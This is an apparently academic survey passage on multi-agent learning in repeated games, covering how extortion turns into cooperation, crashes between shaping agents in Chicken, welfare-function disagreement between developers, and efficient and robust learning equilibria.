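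Two extortioners with fixed policies would do badly together. *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* (Hilbe, Nowak and Traulsen, 2013) notes that each demands χ times what the other gains, which is possible only if both gain nothing. Learning changes this because the extortioner in the table cooperates with probability 5/7 after the other player cooperates, and never after the other player defects. That difference is large enough to turn a naive learner's gradient towards cooperation for any γ above 0.7.

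If both players are extortioners of this kind, each one's gradient raises its own probabilities of cooperating. As each returns cooperation more reliably, the other gains more by offering it. This doesn't prove that they reach full cooperation, because each also becomes more likely to cooperate after a defection, which weakens the other's incentive to cooperate. In Meulemans and colleagues' runs, however, extortion turned into cooperation once two learning-aware agents trained against each other.

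The agents needed foresight to become extortioners, but they don't need it for this last change. Each agent keeps its policy fixed throughout a trial, so neither sees the other learn, and the update they use against each other reduces to the naive gradient.

In a population of naive and learning-aware agents, a learning-aware agent's update adds up the gradients from its games with both types. Games with naive learners move it from defection towards extortion, while games with other learning-aware agents move it from extortion towards cooperation. Agents that began with a 1% chance of cooperating in any situation quickly learned to shape naive learners. Their probability of cooperating in the opening round rose only later, because shaping gives little reason to raise it, and then they began to cooperate with each other. Agents that started from tit-for-tat moved to a policy that taught naive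 learners faster, but still cooperated fully among themselves.

Without naive learners, the population stayed in mutual defection. This is unsurprising in the exact analysis, because the remaining agents all follow the naive gradient, like the naive pairs in the original LOLA experiments. The COALA-PG experiments are a stronger test, because those agents could in principle use their memory of earlier episodes to influence each other. They also needed naive partners to escape mutual defection, and in the mixed population they met them in 75% of their games.

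### How far ahead LOLA looks

LOLA agents learn to cooperate even without naive learners present because each agent's update simulates a naive learner. This simulated learner starts from the opponent's current policy. Meulemans and colleagues argue that if it takes only a few learning steps, it stays close to the real opponent, so the update combines the incentive to shape a learner with the incentive to cooperate with another extortioner. After many steps, the simulated learner no longer resembles the real opponent, and only the incentive to extort remains.

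Researchers trained pairs of LOLA agents with between 1 and 20 lookahead steps, using exact gradients and 64 runs. The agents cooperated when they looked a few steps ahead but earned little when they looked many steps ahead. To find out why, the researchers froze a policy learned with 20 steps and trained a new naive learner against it. The learner cooperated on unfair terms. The low rewards therefore came from two extortioners facing each other, not from unconditional defection. Results improved when the update also included the naive gradient against the real opponent.

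The earlier example, in which player 1 returns cooperation with probability r, shows why more foresight can make an agent less generous. Suppose the simulated partner starts by cooperating half the time and takes steps that add up to K. It then ends up cooperating with probability ½ + K(2r − 1), or 1 if that is lower. Player 1's best choice of r depends on K:

| K | Best r | Player 1's final payoff | Partner's final payoff |
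|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0.55 | 1.45 | 0.1 |

A partner with more time to learn needs less encouragement. The original LOLA update does not capture this effect because it uses a linear approximation, under which extra encouragement still appears useful after the partner has reached full cooperation. This is why larger assumed steps made player 1 more generous in the earlier example.

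### Learning within a single game

Weis and colleagues dropped the division used so far between naive learners, which update often, and shapers, which update rarely. Their agents were recurrent networks that played 100-round dilemmas, half against another learning agent and half against a memory-one policy whose five probabilities were drawn at random. The agents were not told which kind of opponent they faced.

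The researchers trained the agents with either advantage actor-critic (A2C), a standard policy-gradient method, or Predictive Policy Improvement (PPI). PPI trains a network to predict the whole course of a game, including the agent's own actions. The agent uses this network to simulate 15 rounds ahead, shifts its play towards actions that do well in the simulations, and retrains the network on the resulting games. Neither method differentiates through an opponent's updates or trains over many of them, but both led to cooperation between the learning agents in experiments with ten random seeds.

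Weis and colleagues attribute this to what agents learn from playing random opponents. To do well against them, an agent has to infer its opponent's policy from the first rounds and switch to a good reply without changing its parameters. It therefore adapts within one game much as a naive learner does over many updates, which lets another agent extort it. Each agent is thus a naive learner within a game and a shaper across games, as training gradually changes its parameters.

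To test this chain of causes, they built it up one link at a time:

- They trained an agent only against random memory-one policies. It learned to identify an opponent and find a best reply within the game.
- They froze that agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to extort it.
- They took two of these extortioners and trained them against each other. Each drew more cooperation out of the other within a game, and the parameter updates then reinforced the change.

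In the last stage, the PPI agents ended up cooperating, while the A2C agents moved towards cooperation at first but in some runs later fell back into defection. In the middle stage, the A2C extortioner earned about 1.25 per round, more than it would have earned under mutual cooperation. The PPI extortioner earned about 0.9, so it took the larger share of a smaller total. The A2C agent's play was less regular than ordinary extortion, so Weis and colleagues suspect that it had found a complicated trick that worked against its particular opponent.

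The agents defected without the random opponents. They also defected when Weis and colleagues kept the random opponents but told each agent at the start of a game which policy it faced, or that it faced another learner. The researchers conclude that cooperation emerges only if agents have to infer their opponent's behaviour. But telling an agent what it faces also lets it use a separate policy against other learners. Games with random opponents need not affect that policy, which could also explain the defection.

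Weis and colleagues also prove that PPI has equilibria under certain conditions. In an equilibrium, no agent can improve its predictions of the games the agents' own policies produce. The proofs don't show that training reaches an equilibrium or that the players cooperate there. An agent's predictions may also be wrong about actions it never takes, so it could keep defecting because of a mistaken belief about the results of cooperating.

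### Other populations and other games

Extortion can also lead to cooperation in evolutionary models, where successful strategies spread by imitation or inheritance. Hilbe and colleagues studied strategies that enforce a linear relation between the players' payoffs, including extortion, tit-for-tat and more generous strategies. In large populations extortioners couldn't last, because a mutant that gave in to their demands earned more than they earned from each other. But they helped the population to leave defection. When the researchers excluded strategies close to extortion from their simulations, average payoffs fell at every population size, and large populations almost never reached cooperation. Cooperation didn't last forever either, because unconditional cooperators could spread among the generous strategies, which then allowed selfish ones to spread.

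Population size matters more in these models than in gradient learning. In a population of two, a strategy spreads by earning more than its only rival. An extortioner does this by definition, so extortion spreads and payoffs fall to the minimum. Two gradient learners can still reach cooperation because each responds only to its own payoff, not to how it compares with the other's.

Whether a learner starts cooperating also depends on the payoffs. Press and Dyson calculated the gradient for a learner that always defects against an extortioner. It points towards cooperation only if the payoffs of a lone defector and a lone cooperator add up to more than twice the payoff from mutual defection. Payoffs of 5 for the lone defector, 0 for the lone cooperator and 1 for mutual defection satisfy this condition. If the payoff were 2.8 for mutual defection and 3 for mutual cooperation, the game would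 still be a prisoner's dilemma, but the learner would have no reason to start cooperating.

In a Stag Hunt, naive learners can keep a population from reaching the better equilibrium. *Evolution of Societies via Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that, in populations mixing LOLA agents with naive ones, at one setting of the payoffs the LOLA agents brought the whole population to that equilibrium only if they made up more than 86% of it. A modest change in the payoffs reduced the required share to zero.

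More players make shaping harder. In a dilemma with several players, an agent that defects to punish one player also harms everyone who cooperated. Souly, Willi and colleagues (2023), in *Leading the Pack*, tested SHAPER in four games with three to five players and varied how many of the players were shapers:

| Game | What cooperation requires | Effect of adding shapers |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Each cooperator gives up 1 and adds 2 to every other player's payoff | Welfare was highest with about a third of players as shapers and fell when they were the majority |
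| Snowdrift | One player is enough to clear the road for everyone | Welfare rose |
| Stag Hunt | At least half of the players must hunt the stag | No improvement in general |
| Tragedy of the commons | Enough players must pay to preserve a shared resource | No improvement in general |

In the dilemma, welfare fell because the shapers exploited the remaining naive learners too heavily. With a single shaper, the advantage over naive learning also faded as the number of players grew. These results are weaker evidence about rival shapers than they seem, because the training method selected whole groups of shapers that had done well together, making them more like a team than a set of independent agents.

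### What each player gets

Against the extortioner in the first table, a naive learner gets 0.43 per round, which is less than half of what it would get from fair cooperation but more than the 0 it would get with another naive learner. A shaper that keeps changing its policy can take more, as M-FOS and SHAPER did. In Souly and colleagues' games, shapers either scored about the same as the naive players or exploited them heavily. COALA-PG agents trained in a mixed population cooperated with each other in the dilemma but still extorted naive learners.

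People also give in to extortion, at least under some conditions. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* describes laboratory games between people and computer programs. When the games were long and the people knew they were playing a program, the extortionate program earned more than a generous one. In more than half of its games, the extortionate program eventually averaged more than it would have earned from mutual cooperation. This fits Press and Dyson's argument, since people gain little by holding out against a program that won't change its demands.

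Equal terms between two shapers depend on both continuing to adapt. If one fixes an extortionate policy and leaves the other to learn, it can keep the larger share, as the new agents did against the frozen ones in Weis and colleagues' experiments. A difference in learning speed could have the same effect. Meulemans and colleagues chose not to train COALA-PG against LOLA because COALA-PG would observe many complete courses of LOLA's learning, while LOLA would never observe COALA-PG updating. They expected COALA-PG to extort LOLA as it extorts a naive learner.

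## What happens when players prefer different equilibria?

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a shaper that rewards cooperation steers its partner towards an outcome that suits them both. But in Chicken, each driver does best if it goes straight and the other swerves, so each shaper tries to make the other swerve. If both persist, they crash and get 0 each. Two naive learners average 2.5 because one of them ends up swerving.

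### Two shapers in Chicken

LOLA's formula shows how the crash comes about. Let x and y be the players' probabilities of swerving in a single round. With the payoffs used so far (3 each if both swerve, 4 and 1 if only one does, 0 each in a crash), the returns are

V₁ = x + 4y − 2xy and V₂ = y + 4x − 2xy.

Player 1's naive gradient is 1 − 2y, which favours swerving whenever the other driver is likely to go straight. LOLA adds its shaping term. The mixed second derivative of V₂ is −2, because player 2 gains less from swerving when player 1 swerves more, and player 1 gains 4 − 2x from player 2's swerving. The LOLA gradient is therefore

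1 − 2y − 4η(2 − x).

When both drivers are going straight, the gradient equals 1 − 8η, where η is the step size each LOLA agent assumes for the other, so neither starts to swerve if η is above 1/8. If η is above 1/4, the gradient is negative for every x and y, and two LOLA agents crash from any starting point. Against a naive learner, a LOLA agent that keeps going straight earns 4, because the naive learner swerves.

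Experiments with other shapers show the same contrast. Garcia Segura and colleagues had pairs of language models learn repeated Chicken. Two naive learners averaged 2.00 each over ten runs, because either could end up as the one that went straight. A shaper paired with a naive learner consistently went straight and earned 2.98 per round, while its partner earned 1.01.

Lee and colleagues tested shapers against each other. In Chicken, SHAPER and M-FOS, which had trained only against naive learners, went straight when playing copies of themselves and had the two lowest scores. In the tournament between different methods, a naive learner came second of seven. The study's own method, DUOS, learns an update rule that the agent uses to change its policy. A rule trained on the prisoner's dilemma did not give way to SHAPER and M-FOS in Chicken and mostly crashed. But when DUOS trained on Chicken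 only against itself, both copies were swerving within 12 matches, so a shaper can learn to swerve if it trains against other shapers.

The crash also depends on how an agent calculates its update. Willi and colleagues found that, at large assumed step sizes, the original version of LOLA crashed but a version with exact derivatives swerved. Chicken was the only game in which they saw the two versions learn different behaviour. The original version probably crashed because its linear approximation can predict that the opponent will yield more than is possible.

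### Agents that can predict each other

Hutter tested whether greater insight into the opponent prevents such accidents, using transparent agents, each of which can predict how the other will act against it. Two agents that always predicted each other would never finish, so each has to act without a prediction at least one time in a thousand. A policy consists of four probabilities: that the agent uses a prediction, that it cooperates without one, that it cooperates after predicting cooperation, and that it cooperates after predicting defection. The agents play one round at a time and update their policies after each.

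Letting players predict each other's actions makes conditional cooperation possible in a single-round prisoner's dilemma, where LOLA otherwise has no way to encourage cooperation. Even with prediction, naive learners defected. LOLA agents that assumed steps three times as large as the real ones nearly always cooperated after predicting cooperation. Their average payoff was 29.8, compared with 30 for mutual cooperation and 10 for mutual defection. Their behavior resembles a program Caspar Oesterheld proposed in 2019, which occasionally cooperates regardless of its prediction and otherwise copies the action it predicts. Naive learners that started close to that program cooperated for a few hundred steps and then drifted away, because the naive gradient does nothing to keep cooperation conditional.

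In Hutter's Chicken game, each player gets 30 if both swerve and −30 if they crash. If only one swerves, that player gets 0 and the other gets 40. The table shows the average final payoff of a LOLA agent that assumes the step size in the left-hand column. The real step size is 1.

| Assumed step size | Against 1 | Against 3 | Against 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.5 | 9.8 | 40.0 |
| 3 | 33.0 | 21.2 | 39.4 |
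| 10 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 19.9 |

An assumed step size of 3 is the best choice, or within the margin of error of the best, against all three opponents. Competing developers would therefore choose it, but two agents that use it average 21, which is within the margin of error of the 20 that naive learners average. In the dilemma, the same choice led to nearly full cooperation.

These agents used exact derivatives. With the original linear approximation and large assumed steps, both agents went straight and got −30 each, the worst possible outcome. SOS agents did the same, although Letcher and colleagues had designed SOS to prevent such arrogance. SOS stops its shaping term from overriding the LookAhead gradient, but in Chicken the LookAhead gradient can also be wrong. With the payoffs from the previous subsection, it equals 1 − 2η when both drivers go straight. If η is above 1/2, each driver expects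 the other to swerve next and so keeps going straight.

### When both players try to lead

A LOLA agent in Chicken behaves like the driver who locks the steering wheel and counts on the other to swerve. Levi, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The Danger Of Arrogance*, develop this comparison into a general account of shaping. A Stackelberg leader picks the strategy x that maximises V₁(x, y\*(x)), where y\*(x) is the follower's best reply to x. Levi and colleagues show that several learning methods approximate this problem. In each, the agent takes a single gradient step towards its own maximum, and the methods differ in how they handle the follower:

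| Approximation of the follower's best reply | Method |
|---|---|
| One gradient step, ignoring the agent's influence on it | LookAhead |
| One gradient step, including that influence | LOLA with exact derivatives |
| The same, with a linear approximation of the agent's return | Original LOLA |
| Many gradient steps | The Good Shepherd |

This explains why shapers do well against naive learners, which roughly act as followers. Levi and colleagues consider what happens when both players choose as leaders. They call a game coincidental if the resulting outcome is a Nash equilibrium, and non-coincidental otherwise. Informally, a game is coincidental when both players have the same favourite equilibrium. The Stag Hunt is an example, since each leader would hunt stag.

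Chicken is non-coincidental. When both players act as leaders, both go straight, and each would rather have swerved. Levi and colleagues call this failure the Chicken catastrophe. The bargaining game over $10 fails in the same way. The proposer commits to the unfair split, expecting the responder to accept it, but the responder commits to rejecting unfair splits, expecting a fair one, so both get nothing.

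However, the definition doesn't separate good outcomes from bad ones. A single-round prisoner's dilemma is coincidental, because both leaders defect and mutual defection is an equilibrium. Letcher's game in which learners circle forever has no Nash equilibrium, so it is non-coincidental by definition. Yet two leaders in that game get 0 each, while circling learners periodically fall below −1.

### Welfare equilibria

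To avoid the catastrophe, Levi and colleagues change what each leader maximises. Player 1 chooses a welfare function w₁, which scores outcomes using both players' payoffs, and player 2 chooses w₂. A welfare equilibrium is the pair of strategies in which

x maximises w₁(x, y\*(x)) and y maximises w₂(x\*(y), y).

Each player still assumes that the other will reply selfishly. If w₁ is simply V₁, player 1 is an ordinary Stackelberg leader, which Levi and colleagues call greedy. An egalitarian player instead maximises the payoff of the worst-off player. In Chicken with the payoffs used here, an egalitarian player 1 compares outcomes like these:

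| Player 1 swerves with probability | Player 2's best reply | Player 1 expects | Player 2 would get | Worst-off player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Swerve | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.25 | Swerve | 3.75 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Just under 0.5 | Swerve | 3.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.75 | Go straight | 0.75 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 1 | Go straight | 1 | 4 | 1 |

Player 1's best choice is to swerve with probability one half, provided that player 2, who is indifferent at that probability, still swerves. Player 2 reasons the same way, so both swerve half the time and average 2, which is the random equilibrium of Chicken. This is much better than a certain crash but worse than the 3 each would get if both swerved, because they still crash in a quarter of rounds. Each player also gets less than the 3.5 it expected, because the other is leading too.

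The remedy looks better in Levi and colleagues' own version of Chicken. A crash there gives each driver a payoff of −100, so in the random equilibrium each swerves 99% of the time and averages −0.01, compared with 0 if both always swerved.

A welfare equilibrium need not be a Nash equilibrium. If each driver cared only about the other's payoff, both would always swerve and get 3, although either could then gain by going straight.

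The right welfare function also depends on the game. In Bach or Stravinsky, two friends want to attend a concert together but prefer different composers. If they go together, the one who prefers that concert gets 2 and the other gets 1. If they go separately, both get nothing. The egalitarian function ranks the two concerts equally, so it doesn't determine which one they should attend. A function that minimises the gap between their payoffs makes both randomise, and they average 2/3 each. In another of Levi and colleagues' games, minimising the gap leaves both players with 0, while the egalitarian function gives them 2 and 3.

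### Searching for a welfare function

Levi and colleagues therefore let the agent learn which function to use, with a method called Welfare Function Search (WelFuSe). It starts with a short list of functions and a shaping method such as LOLA. It runs 100 learning processes in parallel, each with a randomly chosen function, and records the agent's own final reward in each. To choose the function for a new run, it draws one past run at random for each function on the list and picks the function whose run earned the agent the most. All the policies then start afresh.

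In Chicken, three rounds of 1,000 learning steps were enough. Against naive learners, WelFuSe settled on the greedy function and earned as much as LOLA. Two WelFuSe agents playing each other both switched from the greedy function to a mixture of the other two and avoided the crash. LOLA agents with the same settings crashed, even though they used the exact version that had swerved in Willi and colleagues' experiments, so that version does not reliably avoid crashes either.

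The method needs opponents that will start over several times, which a real competitor rarely would. The functions on its list also depend on the arbitrary units used to measure payoffs. For example, adding 10 to all of one player's payoffs leaves its incentives unchanged but can change which player counts as worst off. Levi and colleagues suggest measuring each player's payoffs relative to what it expects as leader, and scaling them by how far it falls short of that when both players lead. This requires first solving the problem each player faces as leader.

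Whether a player gains from restraint depends on whether the players keep learning. In the tandem game, each rider gains by pedalling hard if the other eases off. Levi and colleagues limited the pedalling forces to between −2 and 3 and calculated the payoffs of fixed strategies. Two greedy players got −30 each, and two egalitarian players got 0 each. When the types were mixed, the greedy player got −6.24 and the egalitarian one −11.24. A player therefore does better by being egalitarian, whatever the other chooses. Hutter let agents keep learning in the same game and found the opposite incentive. Against either kind of opponent, a LOLA agent earned more than an agent using SOS, the more restrained method. But two SOS agents did better than two LOLA agents, so the developers' choice between the methods was a prisoner's dilemma.

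### Developers with different ideas of welfare

Suppose that two developers sincerely want their agents to cooperate but train them separately. Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, argue that the agents can still fail if the developers have different ideas of a good outcome. In a symmetric game such as Bach or Stravinsky, a public coin toss treats both players alike, and every impartial welfare function approves of it. The problem arises when the game is asymmetric:

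| | Bach | Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| **Bach** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Stravinsky** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Bach has the higher total payoff, but the worst-off player gets more under Stravinsky. A coin toss between the two has the highest Nash product and gives the players 3 and 1.5 on average.

Most experiments test agents that have trained together, so they cannot detect this kind of disagreement. Stastny, Treutlein and colleagues, in *Multi-agent learning in mixed-motive coordination problems*, a draft from March 2021, also paired agents from separate training runs. They used LOLA and a generalised version of Lerer and Peysakhovich's tit-for-tat, which treats the plan that maximises a chosen welfare function as cooperation. One function was the sum of payoffs, and the other subtracted a penalty for inequality. The average payoffs per round in the repeated game were:

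| Agents | Trained together | Trained separately |
|---|---|---|
| LOLA | 2.69, 1.34 | 1.30, 0.70 |
| Tit-for-tat, both using the sum | 3.97, 1.01 | 3.87, 0.97 |
| Tit-for-tat, both penalising inequality | 2.00, 2.00 | 2.00, 2.00 |
| Tit-for-tat, one of each | – | 0.00, 0.00 |

LOLA has no explicit welfare function, but in the game Bach or Stravinsky, different runs settled on different patterns: always Bach, always Stravinsky, or alternating between the two. Pairing agents from different runs roughly halved their payoffs. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, LOLA agents from separate runs cooperated without difficulty.

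The 2021 paper repeated the comparison in an asymmetric Coin Game. The players can collect some coins only together, and these coins benefit one player more. A fairer arrangement therefore lets the other player sometimes take a coin alone. A score of 1 means the outcome is the best possible under at least one of the two welfare functions. When both agents used the sum as their welfare function, they scored 0.82. When they used different functions, they scored 0.12 or 0.92, depending on which player had which function. Tit-for-tat made the problem worse because it treated some of the other player's attempts at fairness as defection and punished them.

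Stastny and colleagues propose agents that accept a set of welfare functions and start by following one of them. If the other player appears to be following a different function in the set, the agent draws again from the set instead of punishing. It punishes only behaviour it classifies as real defection. In the pairing that had scored 0.12, the score rose to 0.91 when both players accepted both functions. When only one player did, the score rose to 0.69 or 0.91, depending on which player it was.

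### Bargaining over welfare functions

A flexible agent is easy to exploit, because a stubborn partner can simply wait for it to give way. The draft makes this explicit with a simple protocol for the asymmetric concert game. Each player announces the welfare functions it accepts, and the protocol picks one at random from those they share. If they share none, both fall back on their favourites and get nothing. Neither player gains by announcing only the function that favours the other, so these are the announcements that matter:

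| | Player 2 accepts both | Player 2 accepts only the inequality penalty |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 accepts both** | 3, 1.5 | 2, 2 |
| **Player 1 accepts only the sum** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

This is another game of Chicken. Each player does best by insisting while the other is flexible, and both get nothing if both insist. The random draw doesn't resolve this either, because the players will disagree about the probabilities. The draft calls this "another bargaining problem".

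Stastny and colleagues argue that flexibility generally carries this risk. If both players insist on their favourite equilibrium, neither earns more than it would by giving in, because giving in is a best reply to an opponent that insists. They state this limit more broadly, but their argument doesn't cover cases in which each player follows the equilibrium the other prefers. They also prove that, under certain conditions in repeated games, players whose policies are optimal under two different welfare functions can end up punishing each other permanently.

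Developers may find it easier to agree on a principle than on each outcome. They could choose a welfare function before training and use it in many situations. Requiring the function to be impartial also rules out some demands. Suppose players 1 and 2 get 15 and 10 in one equilibrium, and 1 and 11 in another. Player 2 prefers the second, but no impartial welfare function ranks it higher. Impartiality alone doesn't settle whether a higher total is better than a more equal split.

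Stastny and colleagues also expect developers to accept additional functions for fear of a breakdown, and claim that doing so makes neither player worse off. In the concert game, this claim holds against an opponent that accepts only one function. But if the opponent accepts both, player 1's payoff drops from 4 to 3 when it does the same. A developer therefore has reason to accept both functions only if it thinks the other side may accept just one.

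The draft suggests that rounds of offers and counteroffers might narrow the range of possible agreements. The later paper suggests training agents to discuss which principles should govern the choice. Neither tests its suggestion. Any such negotiation would also need reliable information about what each side wants. The tit-for-tat agents knew each other's rewards exactly, but real developers may have reasons to misstate theirs.

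## When is a learning rule itself an equilibrium choice?

A developer who chooses between naive learning and LOLA is playing a game against whoever builds the other agent. Foerster and colleagues worked out part of this game for the repeated prisoner's dilemma by pairing naive learners, LOLA agents and second-order LOLA agents, which assume their opponent uses ordinary LOLA. The table gives the average rewards per round, with the row player's first. The game is symmetric, so the last row mirrors the last column.

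| | Naive | LOLA | Second-order LOLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Naive** | −1.99, −1.99 | −1.54, −1.28 | −1.46, −1.46 |
| **LOLA** | −1.28, −1.54 | −1.04, −1.04 | −1.14, −1.17 |
| **Second-order LOLA** | −1.46, −1.46 | −1.17, −1.14 | not tested |

LOLA earns more than naive learning whether the opponent uses naive learning, LOLA or second-order LOLA. If both developers use LOLA, one that switches to second-order LOLA lowers its reward from −1.04 to −1.17. LOLA against LOLA is therefore a Nash equilibrium among these three rules. Second-order LOLA against itself would also be an equilibrium if each agent earned at least −1.14, which is what LOLA earns against second-order LOLA.

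An equilibrium has to withstand every alternative, though, and this list is short. Foerster and colleagues suggested that a pair of LOLA agents is stable among rules that follow local gradients, but left open whether a wider search could find a way to exploit LOLA. Lu and colleagues later found one with M-FOS, whose genetic-algorithm version earned −0.73 against LOLA in their experiments, while two LOLA agents earned −1.09 each. A developer facing LOLA would gain by switching from LOLA to M-FOS, at least if we ignore the practice M-FOS needs beforehand.

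### From policies to learning rules

Clifton and Riché, in *Towards cooperation in learning games*, define the learning game formally and call the underlying game, in which players choose policies, the base game. A learning rule σ takes the history of play so far and returns the policy to use next. Player i's payoff in the learning game is its expected average reward in the long run:

Vᵢ(σ₁, σ₂) = the limit, as T grows, of the expected value of (rᵢ(1) + … + rᵢ(T)) / T.

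If the average never settles, they use the lowest value that it keeps returning to. The rules σ₁ and σ₂ form a learning equilibrium if

V₁(σ₁′, σ₂) ≤ V₁(σ₁, σ₂) for every rule σ₁′, and V₂(σ₁, σ₂′) ≤ V₂(σ₁, σ₂) for every rule σ₂′.

The equilibrium is welfare-optimal if it also maximises a chosen welfare function, such as V₁ + V₂. When payoffs are long-run averages, the rewards in any finite stretch of play don't affect them, so a player can spend a million rounds teaching its partner without lowering its payoff. M-FOS instead maximises its reward over 100 episodes. A rule can be in equilibrium under one of these measures but not the other.

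Much research on multi-agent learning studies whether a learning rule converges to a Nash equilibrium of the base game. Clifton and Riché object that even then, a player may gain by choosing a different rule. For example, two naive learners in the repeated dilemma end up in permanent defection, which is a Nash equilibrium. Yet a player who had used LOLA from the start would have finished with −1.28 instead of −1.99, because its opponent would have learned a different policy. The test for a Nash equilibrium of the base game misses this gain because it holds the opponent's policy fixed. The test for a learning equilibrium fixes only the opponent's learning rule, so the opponent's policy can change in response to what the player does.

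Naive learning also does badly when learning rules compete in evolutionary models. McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues (2021), in *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, find that selfish learning is unstable in most classical two-player repeated games. If evolution acts on long-run payoffs, it favours rules that also give weight to the other player's payoff. The researchers also analysed data from people playing a repeated dilemma, and found that selfish learning couldn't fully explain the players' behaviour when fairness conflicted with earning more.

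### Efficient learning equilibrium

*Efficient learning equilibrium* (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 2004) sets a stricter standard. The players don't know the payoffs at the start, and the same pair of rules must be in equilibrium whatever the payoffs turn out to be. If both players follow the rules, each must soon earn about as much as in some Nash equilibrium of the single-round game. If one player departs from its rule, any gain must soon become negligible. "Soon" means within a number of rounds that grows only polynomially with the number of actions and the precision required, since a threat that takes exponentially long to work would hardly deter anyone.

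Rules that meet this standard exist for every two-player repeated game with perfect monitoring, where each player sees both players' actions and payoffs. Brafman and Tennenholtz prove this by constructing such rules. The players first explore by following a fixed script. In the dilemma, player 1 cooperates twice and then defects twice, while player 2 alternates between cooperating and defecting, so both have seen every outcome after four rounds. With k actions each, exploration takes k² rounds. Both players then compute a Nash equilibrium of the single-round game, using a shared rule to select one if there are several, and play it from then on.

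If either player departs from the script or from the equilibrium, the other punishes it by minimising its payoff. The punisher may not yet know the payoffs, so it assumes that any outcome it hasn't seen gives the deviator the lowest payoff possible. It plays the strategy that would most limit the deviator's average payoff if this were true, and updates its payoff table whenever a new outcome occurs. Suppose that in the dilemma the punisher knows no payoffs and starts by cooperating. The deviator defects and gets 0. The punisher records this and switches to defecting, after which the deviator can't get more than −2 in any round. A deviator can keep some outcomes hidden by avoiding them. But in rounds where the punisher learns nothing new, the deviator earns on average no more than it could have secured anyway, and the punisher can learn something new at most k² times.

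In the dilemma, this construction leads to mutual defection, the only Nash equilibrium of a single round. Neither player would gain by abandoning its learning rule, but both earn as little as two naive learners do.

Brafman and Tennenholtz therefore also construct a version that maximises the sum of the payoffs. After exploring, the players repeat the pair of actions with the highest total, under the same threat of punishment. In the dilemma they cooperate, because each gets −1 by cooperating and at most −2 if the other punishes it. In some games, that pair gives one player less than it could secure alone, so the other makes a side payment to keep it cooperating. With these payments, a surplus-maximising equilibrium exists for every two-player repeated game with perfect monitoring. It also exists for stochastic games if the players know roughly how long the best joint policy takes to approach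 its long-run average payoff.

The proof sketch for repeated games sets the payment at half the players' combined gain over what they could secure alone, but this isn't always enough. Suppose player 2 can give up 1 point so that player 1 gains 2. The combined gain is 1, so player 1 would pay ½, and player 2 would still lose ½ by helping. The theorem still holds if the payment is instead half the difference between the two gains. In this example, the payment is (2 − (−1))/2 = 1.5, which leaves each player ½ better off.

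The threat of punishment also depends on monitoring. Brafman and Tennenholtz show this with two games in which player 1's payoffs are identical:

| Actions of players 1 and 2 | Player 1's payoff in both games | Player 2's payoff in game A | Player 2's payoff in game B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, first | 6 | 0 | 9 |
| First, second | 0 | 100 | 1 |
| Second, first | 5 | −100 | 11 |
| Second, second | 1 | 500 | 10 |

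In game A, player 2 does better with its second action whatever player 1 does, and the only equilibrium gives player 1 a payoff of 1 and player 2 a payoff of 500. In game B, player 2 always does better with its first action, and the only equilibrium gives them 6 and 9. An efficient learning equilibrium has to reach these outcomes, because no others give both players that much. But if player 1 sees only the actions and its own payoffs, it can't tell the games apart. Player 2 can then behave in game B as if it were playing game A, which raises its payoff from 9 to 10 and cuts player 1's from 6 to 1. So no pair of learning rules can be an efficient learning equilibrium in both games. The argument relies on requiring that both players get their equilibrium payoffs, so it doesn't rule out learning equilibria that guarantee less.

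If the two players' payoffs are always identical, each needs to see only its own actions and payoffs. Both play at random until they have almost certainly tried every combination, and then each repeats the action that first produced its highest payoff. The prospects are worse when interests conflict. Shah and Marden (2026) prove in *On the Fragility of Efficiency* that no rule using so little information can both guarantee the highest welfare and be incentive-compatible across a broad class of games. A later section explains this result.

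Even with perfect monitoring, the developers have to agree in advance on details such as the exploration script and the equilibrium, because an agent that uses a different one looks like a deviator. Brafman and Tennenholtz suggest that a mediator with no enforcement power could recommend the rules and payments. The payoff table grows exponentially with the number of players, and when there are more than two, the others may need to communicate to punish a deviator together.

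### Recovering from mistakes

Punishment never ends in this construction, so a single accidental slip during exploration can permanently ruin the players' payoffs. In *Robust Learning Equilibrium*, Ashlagi, Monderer and Tennenholtz (2006) therefore require rules to recover. Rules form a robust learning equilibrium if they form a learning equilibrium no matter what the players did in any finite number of rounds before starting to follow them. The rules can still take those earlier rounds into account.

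In one example of rules that fail this test, two players alternate between outcomes that give them 1 and 5 each, for an average of 3. After any unexpected payoff, both switch permanently to an action that gives them 0. This switch deters deviation, so the rules form a learning equilibrium. But if both players choose the wrong action in the first round, they stay at 0 forever, and in one of the example's two possible games, a player could then get 1 per round by abandoning its rule.

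The main application is a repeated auction. In each round, buyers make whole-number bids on an item, and the highest bidder pays its bid. Each buyer knows its own valuation of the item and afterwards sees only the winning bid and how many buyers made it. Under the rule MaxBid, a buyer starts at 1 and then bids one more than the highest rival bid it has seen in a window of recent rounds, but never more than its valuation minus one. If it has been the sole winner throughout the window, it lowers its bid by one. With valuations of 7 and 5, the first buyer's bids rise to 5 and the second's stop at 4. The first buyer then wins every round and gains 2 each time, while the second gets nothing.

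These bids are a Nash equilibrium of the single auction, and MaxBid reaches it for any window length. But with a window of one round, MaxBid isn't a learning equilibrium. The second buyer can repeat the bids 1, 1, 3, which make the first buyer cycle through 4, 3, 2. The second buyer then wins every third round at a price of 3, for an average payoff of 2/3 per round instead of 0.

A longer window makes this less profitable. After each win by the second buyer, the first buyer bids higher for as long as it remembers that win, so the second can win only a limited number of times per window. If the window grows without limit, these wins become too rare to affect the long-run average, and Ashlagi and colleagues prove that MaxBid is then a learning equilibrium.

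If buyers remember every round, however, one mistake can affect their bids forever. Suppose the buyers' valuations are 7 and 3, and the second buyer accidentally bids 5 in the first round. The first buyer will then bid 6 forever, even though the second buyer never bids more than 2 again and a bid of 3 would win. A robust learning equilibrium requires the window to keep growing and old rounds to eventually drop out of it. A buyer that uses the most recent half of all rounds meets both conditions. The result also holds if the auction reports false winning bids for a finite time.

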